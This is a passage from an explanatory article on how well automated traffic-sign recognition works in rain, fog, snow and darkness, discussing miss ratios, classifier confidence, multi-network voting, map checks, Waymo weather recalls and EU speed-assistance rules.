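Extra frames can greatly reduce the share of signs missed. If the system misses a sign in each frame with probability q, and the errors are independent, it misses the sign in all n frames with probability qⁿ. Doubling the number of frames squares the miss ratio, which would turn 0.52% into less than 0.003%. Getting from 0.52% to the 0.27% in heavy snow would take only 12% more frames, or a speed about 11% lower. Real errors are not independent, because a sign behind a branch is hard to find in every frame, so the vehicles would have to slow down by more than 11%.

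The system missed 0.32% of signs in towns, 0.66% on rural roads and 1.16% on highways, which fits this explanation. But highway signs may also stand further from the lane, and Lazar and colleagues publish no speeds for the road or weather categories.

Drivers usually slow down in fog as well, yet the miss ratio there was higher, probably because fog hides the sign during the distant part of the approach, where a slower vehicle would gain most of its extra frames. In the earlier estimate, fog with an optical range of 200 m delayed the first reliable reading from 100 m to 48 m before the sign. If fog delays detection by the same amount, the useful stretch, which ends 20 m before the sign, shrinks from 80 m to 28 m. Even at 50 km/h, the camera then gets only about 60 useful frames, fewer than at 100 km/h in clear air.

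Time of day could also explain the surprising result for heavy snow. The system missed 0.67% of signs by day, 0.36% at dusk or dawn and 0.17% at night. The difference between day and night is larger than that between clear weather and any other weather in the table. If 80% of the signs in heavy snow were filmed at night and the rest by day, the expected miss ratio based on time of day alone would be 0.27%, which is what Lazar and colleagues measured. Night sequences made up 29% of the collection, so 80% would be unusual, but even a smaller excess of night driving would account for part of the difference.

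To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare drives in rain, snow and clear weather on the same roads, at the same speed and time of day. Until then, the result is good evidence that the system kept finding signs in most rain and snow, but no evidence that rain or snow makes signs easier to see.

### Signs that nobody counted

A miss ratio depends on which signs people record as present. Lazar and colleagues had annotators review and correct the labels, but they acknowledge that distant signs are hard to verify at night, so they treat the night figure as a lower bound on the true miss ratio. The same problem should affect figures for fog and heavy snow, because weather that hides a sign from the detector may also hide it from the annotator.

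Suppose a foggy road has 1,000 signs, the annotators can see 900 of them, and the system misses six of those. The reported miss ratio is 0.67%. If the system also missed the 100 signs that the annotators couldn't see, the true ratio would be 10.6%. Annotators could avoid much of this error by checking a recording of the same road in clear weather, as Sakaridis and colleagues did for ACDC.

The paper is also unclear about whether its evaluation included covered signs. One passage describes using a classifier to remove signs whose defining features are hidden, so that the scores reflect the detector and not poor visibility. According to another, the evaluation included all objects within 200 m, without filtering. If the researchers removed covered signs, the snow results may leave out some signs that snow had stuck to.

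The miss ratio also doesn't count false reports. A system that reports signs on weak evidence in fog would have a low miss ratio there but report many signs that don't exist. On the difficult scenes that Lazar and colleagues used to test their tracker, precision was 0.71, so nearly three in ten of the reported boxes were wrong. They don't give precision separately for each kind of weather.

Another part of the system sorts detected signs into readable, unreadable and facing away, counting blurred, badly weathered and partly hidden signs as unreadable. With LiDAR, it correctly sorted 93% of the readable signs and 90% of the unreadable ones. The share of unreadable signs in each kind of weather would be more useful than the miss ratio, because a vehicle that finds a speed-limit sign but can't read it still doesn't know the limit. Lazar and colleagues didn't publish that share, and outside researchers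 can't work it out because the recordings are private.

### Live system or labelling tool?

Lazar and colleagues describe the system as part of a driving pipeline, where it sends its output to the planner. But several details suggest that they ran it on stored recordings, probably to produce labels for training other networks.

One version of Lazar and colleagues' three-dimensional detector combines ten LiDAR sweeps "from the future", meaning sweeps recorded after the moment it is analysing. The vehicle is closer to the sign by then, so more pulses hit the sign. A vehicle on the road would have to wait for these sweeps. The tracker also has to wait for later frames to fill gaps, because it interpolates between detections on either side. Lazar and colleagues refer to their training labels when explaining why they compared different lighting conditions. They don't give a processing time or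 name the computer that ran the system.

A labelling tool can use a large network and take as long as it needs. A live version would have to work with less computing power and only past frames, so it would probably miss more signs, though the published results don't show how many more.

### Why is night both the best and the worst condition?

Qualcomm's lowest miss ratio was at night, but night images had poor legibility in the Virginia study by Kassing and colleagues. The results are compatible because the two teams used different tasks and equipment.

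Lazar and colleagues measured whether the system detected the sign. At night, headlights make the sign's sheeting bright against a dark background, while by day the sign has to be picked out from shopfronts, trees and other clutter. Kassing and colleagues scored how legible the sign's characters were, from 0 to 5, and a bright, obvious sign can still have unreadable lettering.

Motion blur smears the roadside sign 50 m ahead in the earlier examples by between four and five pixels when the vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and the camera uses a night-time exposure of about 33 milliseconds. The sign is still easy to find, but the thin strokes of its digits blur into one another.

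The Virginia team's equipment included GoPro action cameras, and unexpected problems with image quality affected its night-time scores. Kassing and colleagues recommend a more sensitive camera that can take short exposures in low light. They also found overhead signs easier to read than roadside ones, which passing traffic often blocked. By day, larger lettering helped only up to a height of about 12 inches (30 cm). Their data suggested that larger lettering would help cameras identify characters at night from about 150 m.

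The Virginia team's vehicle also carried an instrument that could have filled one of the gaps in Qualcomm's data. It sent a green laser beam through 1.83 m of air beside the roof and calculated the meteorological optical range from how much light was lost. Such an instrument lets researchers record fog density for each picture of a sign instead of labelling the whole drive "fog". The team met little bad weather, so it recommended that later studies examine weather, including dew on the sign.

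### A road test on a small computer

Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested a system that could run live in an ordinary car. It ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer that costs $399 as a development kit, and had no LiDAR. A YOLOv8 network found the signs, and a ResNet-50 network then classified each as one of 41 types.

Before driving with the system, they tested it on videos from Indian roads at night and in rain. The table gives mAP at a lenient overlap threshold of 0.5. Accuracy is the share of all labelled signs that the system both located and identified correctly. Precision and recall are averaged over the types of sign.

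| Video | mAP | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy city streets | 73.1% | 75.2% | 72.1% | 75.3% |
| Rain | 61.2% | 54.1% | 72.7% | 68.6% |
| Unlit rural roads | 56.6% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 62.1% |

In rain, precision was 21 points lower than on the busy streets, but recall was about the same. Mishra and colleagues credit the recall to a step that stores recent readings of each tracked sign. Once at least three of the last five readings agree with enough confidence, the program locks in the label and changes it only if it gets stronger evidence for another. The program therefore keeps the label if a raindrop blurs the sign for a few frames, but it can also lock in a wrong label.

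This memory raised accuracy on the busy streets from 64.8% to 75.3%. But when Mishra and colleagues added the tracking, memory and filtering steps to a rival detector, its accuracy fell from 72.9% to 67.0%. This was partly because a filter relabelled many small boxes as unknown, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

The difference between the results for the rain video and the city video may not be due to rain alone, because the roads were also different. The average sign was nearly the same size in both videos, so distance is unlikely to explain the gap. Only 2,622 of the rain video's 12,247 frames contain labelled signs, which would last about a minute and a half at 30 frames a second. The annotators also left out signs below a minimum visibility, which could make the rain result look better than it was.

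On the unlit rural roads, detection was the main problem. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the detector had difficulty finding bright signs against a dark background, while the classifier worked fairly well on the signs it received. This conflicts with Qualcomm's finding that signs are easiest to find at night. Qualcomm had LiDAR and probably needed to detect each sign only once during the approach, whereas Mishra and colleagues scored every frame. The average rural sign in their video also covered only about a third as many pixels as the average city sign.

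The study gives another reason to distrust scores from stored images. Three existing recognisers had an mAP of 90% to 94% on selected night-time images from Indian roads, but 60% to 70% on video from the same collection. The image set excluded frames with severe glare or motion blur, which a vehicle would have to handle. Even the video scores may be too high for unfamiliar roads, because the training images came from the same recordings.

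Mishra and colleagues then mounted the computer and a webcam on a dashboard and drove 26 km in 55 minutes, at up to 71 km/h. The system processed 16.18 frames a second and made 10,371 recognition decisions without overheating. The paper's main account of the drive includes no accuracy figure and no mention of rain or fog, so the drive shows that the system is fast and stable, but not that it is reliable in bad weather.

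The system took 66 milliseconds to find the signs in the moving car, compared with 37 in the earlier tests, and it ran its detector on only every third frame. At 71 km/h, the car therefore travelled about 4 m between detections. At 30 m/s it would travel between 5 and 6 m. In fog with an optical range of 50 m, the earlier estimate put the first reliable reading at 24 m from the sign. At that speed, the detector would run about four times before the car passed the sign. The system needs three matching readings to fix a label, so it could make only one error.

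Frame rate is a poor guide to how well a sign-recognition system performs. One system was worse at finding signs on unlit rural roads than on busy streets, yet it ran fastest on the rural roads, partly because it did not have to classify the signs it missed.

### Evidence from braking tests in fog

Incident reports could show the consequences of missed signs, but a vehicle does not log a sign it fails to detect. To find the miss, an investigator would need the camera recording and an independent list of the signs along the road. If the vehicle got the correct speed limit from its map, the error might go unnoticed.

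Tests of complete cars in artificial weather are easier to check, but the published ones concern braking. In 2026 the German motoring club ADAC and its Belgian counterpart Touring tested six cars in a weather hall in Roding, Germany. According to Interia's *Ważny system zawodzi przy złej pogodzie*, each car drove at 30 km/h towards a stationary vehicle with its rear lights on, and towards a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h. The testers ran each scenario three times, or twice if the first two results agreed.

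No car passed every scenario. The overall scores were:

| Car | Sensors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes CLA | Camera and radar | 92% |
| Nio EL6 | Camera, radar and LiDAR | 88% |
| Tesla Model Y | Cameras only | 78% |
| Subaru Impreza | Stereo cameras | 77% |
| VW T-Roc | Not given | 65% |
| BYD Seal | Not given | 38% |

Dense fog was the hardest condition. According to Welingelichte Kringen, a Dutch news site, almost all the cars failed in it. Auto-Medienportal's *ADAC testet Assistenzsysteme im Regen und Nebel* reports that the Nio, the only car with LiDAR, reacted inadequately or not at all when visibility was below 20 m. The Mercedes detected the obstacles and stopped in time, but Interia reports that in light fog with rain it began braking for the pedestrian and then stopped braking.

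Fog that dense would make it almost impossible to read a sign early. If 20 m of visibility means an optical range of 20 m, only 0.06% of a sign's contrast remains at 50 m. A difference of 150 grey levels between the sign's face and its digits shrinks to less than a tenth of one level, which an ordinary camera image can't record. At 10 m, about 33 levels remain, but a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h passes the sign 1.2 seconds later.

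The ranking of the cars is weak evidence of which would read signs best. Radar can detect a stationary car in fog but can't read the number on a speed-limit sign, so the Mercedes's success doesn't show that its camera had a clear view. The Tesla is a closer comparison because it has only cameras. It coped with rain and light fog, and in harder cases it detected the obstacle or warned the driver but made no emergency stop. Its results are still indirect evidence, because a car with its rear lights on is much larger and easier to see than a sign, and the score also depends on when the software brakes.

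Official safety ratings may not provide better evidence soon. Interia reports that Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, planned to take bad weather into account from 2026, but would rely on manufacturers' data instead of its own tests.

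## What can a vehicle do when it cannot read a sign?

A driverless vehicle has to detect that a reading is unreliable before it can respond safely. Its classifier outputs an answer even for a blank disc or a smeared digit, so the vehicle cannot judge a reading from the answer alone. The classifier's confidence, the state of the camera, other readings of the same sign, or a map can provide better evidence. If doubt remains, the vehicle can slow down, assume the lowest plausible speed limit, or stop. Its operator can also keep it off the road when the weather makes signs hard to read.

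### Why a network can be confident and wrong

A classifier computes a raw score z for each type of sign, then converts the raw scores into confidences that add up to 1:

p = exp(z) / (sum of exp(z) over all types)

The confidence depends only on the differences between raw scores. Suppose a clear 50 sign gets raw scores of 5 for "50" and 1 for "80", with much lower scores for every other type. The confidence in "50" is then 0.98. In fog, all the raw scores might fall by 4 because the image contains little evidence for any sign. The differences stay the same, so the confidence is still 0.98.

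The training loss, −ln p, keeps falling as p, the probability that the network assigns to the correct sign, approaches 1. Training therefore keeps widening the gap between the correct sign's score and the other scores, even for images that the network already classifies correctly. If all the training images are clear, the network does not learn to narrow the gap when the digits are missing.

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the network is right, so that readings with a confidence of 0.95 are correct 95% of the time. Engineers commonly correct miscalibrated confidence by dividing all the raw scores by a constant, which they choose using labelled images kept out of training. A constant of 2 would lower the 0.98 above to 0.88 without changing the network's answer. But a constant chosen on clear images may be far too small for fog. Gao and colleagues warn that a high score does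 not always mean a correct reading, but they did not measure how large the mismatch was.

A confidence threshold for accepting readings is unreliable if the scores are poorly calibrated. Suppose acting on a wrong speed limit is ten times as harmful as having no reading. The vehicle should then accept a reading only if 10 × (1 − p) is less than 1, where p is the probability that the reading is right, so the confidence must be above 0.9. If readings scored 0.95 are right only 70% of the time in fog, the vehicle will still accept them, and the expected harm will be three times that of having no reading.

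### Detecting a blocked camera or poor visibility

A separate network can check the image for blur, ice or dirt. In *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022) propose training such a detector on artificially damaged images. When it detected a problem, the rest of the system would treat the sign reading as unreliable. They describe this as work in progress and give no results.

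False alarms could be a problem because most frames are good. If 5% of frames are bad, and the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the good ones, about 30% of its alarms are false. Requiring an alarm in several successive frames would remove many of the false ones and still catch a dirty lens, which affects one frame after another.

In fog, the camera may be working perfectly, so the vehicle has to measure visibility instead. It could estimate the optical range from landmarks, as Ding and colleagues did, and then calculate the distance at which it should be able to read a sign. In the earlier estimate for an optical range of 200 m, the first reliable reading came at 48 m, so a confident reading at 100 m would be suspect.

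A vehicle can also compare the signs its camera detects with those listed on a map. If a system normally misses 5% of signs and its errors are independent, it will miss three in a row about once in 8,000 times. Three misses in a row therefore suggest a blocked camera, poor visibility or an outdated map. This check can also reveal frost on the signs themselves, which a test of the lens or the air would not.

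### The test of 13 camera failures

Atif and colleagues, at the universities of Florence and Tartu, measured how much a classifier gains from combining several frames or networks when the camera is faulty. They used cropped sign images from German, Belgian and Italian collections and simulated 13 failures, including blur, dirt, ice, condensation, raindrops and a broken lens. Varying the strength and pattern of these failures produced 103 versions of each collection.

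They tested three networks, AlexNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV2, on single frames and on windows of three frames. To combine the readings, they trained a small second classifier on the networks' confidence scores. With two networks and three frames, for example, this classifier takes six lists of scores and gives one answer. The table shows the best accuracy on undamaged images.

| Method | German | Belgian | Italian |
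|---|---|---|---|
| One network, one frame | 99.35% | 99.72% | 96.03% |
| Two networks, one frame | 100% | 99.88% | 99.48% |
| Three frames | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Damage lowered the accuracy of single networks on single frames, sometimes severely. Even banding, which covers the image with faint lines, lowered the best network's accuracy on German signs by 3.1 to 4.7 percentage points. With three frames, one network classified every German sign correctly under six of the failures: blur, colour fringes, condensation, dead pixels, dirt and a fault that leaves each pixel with only one colour. Atif and colleagues had damaged all the frames, so the network had no clean one to rely on.

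Ice, a broken lens, extreme brightness or darkness, and noise remained difficult for every method. Adding networks to the three-frame window helped with some failures, but a single network did better on others. On Belgian signs, where the three frames come from three cameras at the same moment, the window gave perfect accuracy only for colour fringes.

The choice of network also mattered. Atif and colleagues used LIME, a tool that estimates which parts of an image most influenced a classification. AlexNet relied on areas spread across the sign, whereas InceptionV3 relied on a few areas close together. They suggest this made InceptionV3 more fragile, since one scratch could cover most of those areas.

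These results are of little use for judging how often speed limits are misread. Atif and colleagues sorted the signs into only nine broad groups, too few to separate individual limits, so confusing a 50 with an 80 could count as correct. They simulated condensation and drops on the lens but not fog in the air. They also measured whether the final answer was right, but not whether disagreement between frames could be used to detect a wrong one.

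### When do several networks make the same mistake?

Suppose three networks each misread 5% of signs, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

A majority vote is therefore wrong at most 0.7% of the time, about a seventh as often as a single network. The error rate may be even lower, because two mistaken networks may choose different signs and leave no majority.

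Fog can remove this gain by misleading all three networks in the same way. If fog causes every error this way, the vote is wrong 5% of the time, the same as a single network. If fog accounts for four of the five percentage points and the remaining errors are independent, the vote is still wrong about 4% of the time. The networks agree on the wrong readings that fog causes, so the vehicle gets no warning from disagreement.

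Gao and colleagues' results show that networks share many errors even without added weather. Their three networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, had error rates of 5.8%, 2.6% and 1.9% on the German signs. If those errors were independent, two or more networks would be wrong on about 0.3% of images, but the majority vote was wrong on 2.1%, seven times as many.

Gao and colleagues also tried a weighted average of the networks' confidences. The weights, inversely proportional to the risk scores described earlier, were 0.573 for EfficientNetB0, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.126 for AlexNet.

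| Method | Accuracy | Serious errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Equal average of confidences | 98.32% | 14 | 47 |
| Weighted average of confidences | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |

The majority vote did worse than the best network because the two weaker networks could outvote it. The weighted average did best. On 6,315 images, it made 17 fewer errors than EfficientNetB0, including six fewer serious ones. When Gao and colleagues divided the images differently for another test, the weighted average made 14 serious errors and EfficientNetB0 made 16, so it is uncertain whether the weighted average is safer.

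The weights also limit what the weaker networks can correct. If EfficientNetB0 gives a wrong answer a confidence above 0.87, the other two cannot overturn it, even if both give the correct sign full confidence.

The study tested small pixel changes designed to cause errors, not bad weather. The stronger type of attack cut EfficientNetB0's accuracy from 98% to 55%. The weighted average of the networks reached only 62%, though it reduced serious errors from 118 to 48. Fog is a different kind of disturbance, but the test shows that combining networks helps much less when the same disturbance affects them all.

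### Checking the reading against a map

A stored map can supply a speed limit that the camera can't read. Fog doesn't affect the map, so its errors differ from the camera's. The European Commission's rule on speed assistance describes a camera combined with satellite positioning and digital maps as the most reliable option. Maserati and some Nissan models already combine the camera with navigation data, according to Jalopnik.

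How far a vehicle should trust its map depends on the weather and the road. Suppose the map gives a limit of 80, there is a 2% chance that the sign has changed to 50, and the camera reads "50". In fog, the camera might read a real 50 correctly 70% of the time and misread an 80 as 50 5% of the time. The two explanations then compare as follows:

Still 80, misread: 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049

Changed to 50, read correctly: 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.014

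In fog, the map is 3.5 times as likely to be right as the camera. In clear air, with rates of 98% and 0.1%, the camera would be 20 times as likely to be right as the map. At roadworks, where the chance of a changed sign might be 30%, the camera would be six times as likely to be right, even in fog.

Temporary signs are therefore the main weakness of maps. The EU rule requires carmakers to offer map updates at least once a year. That is far too infrequent for roadworks, so the rule's tests use signs whose positions are not in the vehicle's map. The system can pass by reading the signs with a camera or by receiving live information from other vehicles.

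A temporary change to a road can have serious consequences. In April 2026, six driverless vehicles run by the US taxi company Waymo failed to recognise ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and drove into motorway construction zones, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Road authorities had planned these closures, so an up-to-date map could have included them. The filing doesn't mention bad weather.

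Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and restricted motorway driving while it worked on a remedy. The new software recognises construction zones better and reduces speed when the vehicle may be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available to vehicles that enter a zone.

### Slowing down and choosing a limit

Slowing down gives a vehicle more frames of each sign and a shorter stopping distance. To stop at a stop sign that it first reads at distance Z, its speed v must satisfy

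v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ Z

where t is the delay before braking and a the deceleration. The table uses the earlier estimates of reading distance, a delay of 0.5 seconds and gentle braking at 3 m/s².

| Optical range | First reliable reading | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100 m | 83 km/h |
| 400 m | 63 m | 65 km/h |
| 200 m | 48 m | 56 km/h |
| 100 m | 35 m | 47 km/h |
| 50 m | 24 m | 38 km/h |

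Harder braking would allow higher speeds on a dry road. On ice, where a vehicle might brake at only 1 m/s², the highest speed in the densest fog would be 23 km/h. But a vehicle that is much slower than the surrounding traffic risks being hit from behind.

When a speed-limit sign is unreadable, the vehicle can keep to the lowest plausible limit for that road until a map or another sign confirms the limit. In the foggy example above, the map's limit of 80 was more likely, but there was a 22% chance that the limit was 50. Driving at 50 would usually add little time to the trip.

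Assuming the stricter speed limit is not always safer. According to Gao and colleagues, misreading a 120 limit as 60 could cause a serious accident, just as misreading 60 as 120 could. On a motorway, a vehicle may do better to slow gradually and match slower traffic than to brake sharply for a doubtful "50". Caution is simpler at a junction, where the vehicle can treat an unreadable eight-sided sign as a stop sign and prepare to give way wherever it can't establish who has priority.

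If the camera stays blocked, the vehicle may have to pull over. It should look for a place away from moving traffic, because a vehicle stopped in its lane in fog is a danger to others. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes heating elements and automatic cleaning that keep the sensors clear so vehicles can keep driving.

### When does Waymo restrict its service?

In October 2025, Waymo stated that its vehicles could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures. It had driven them tens of thousands of miles in snow and was still validating them for snowier winter weather. The vehicles slow down when they detect low grip, and they share weather data with the rest of the local fleet. Waymo uses local conditions to decide when the vehicles may operate, but the statement gives no minimum visibility or maximum rainfall, and it doesn't mention traffic signs.

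Slowing down is not always enough on a flooded road. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). As an interim remedy, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep vehicles away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

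Despite those restrictions, a Waymo vehicle got stuck during a downpour in Atlanta in May, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026). Waymo also suspended its service in Texas because forecasters expected severe storms. According to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, the disruption affected five of the 11 cities where Waymo had been offering paid rides.

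An operator that suspends service because of a forecast doesn't have to rely on each vehicle to recognise danger in time. It could do the same for dense fog, basing the decision on the distance at which its vehicles can read signs. However, Waymo made these suspensions because of flooding and storms, so they don't show how poor visibility has to be before it withdraws its vehicles.

### What does European law require?

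The EU rule on speed assistance requires the system to have the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the distance on a test drive of about 400 km. It must also reach 80% separately on urban roads, other ordinary roads, and motorways or similar roads. At least 15% of the drive must take place in darkness. Carmakers have to maintain this level of reliability for 14 years after they build the vehicle.

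Measuring reliability by distance can hide dangerous errors. A system could have the wrong limit for 40 km of the test and still pass. If it missed a 400 m stretch outside a school where the limit is 30 km/h, the error would be only 0.1% of the test distance.

The standard excludes bad weather as well as faded signs. A system has to meet it only when nothing covers the signs and no fog, heavy rain or snow affects their visibility. The separate test of individual signs also requires a road surface free of standing water, snow and ice. The carmaker and the testing body can use other conditions only if both agree.

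The rule requires a warning light when the system detects that something is blocking its sensor, except for temporary causes such as sun glare. It does not set a standard for how reliably the system must detect a blockage. If the system cannot determine the speed limit because a sign is missing, partly hidden or ambiguous, it must alert the driver. It may show an assumed limit, but only with a question mark beside it.

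A question mark is useful only if a driver can look at the road and decide. The rule also lets speed assistance switch itself off while an automated system controls the vehicle's speed, so the rule's 90% standard does not guarantee that a driverless vehicle will read speed limits that well, even in clear weather.
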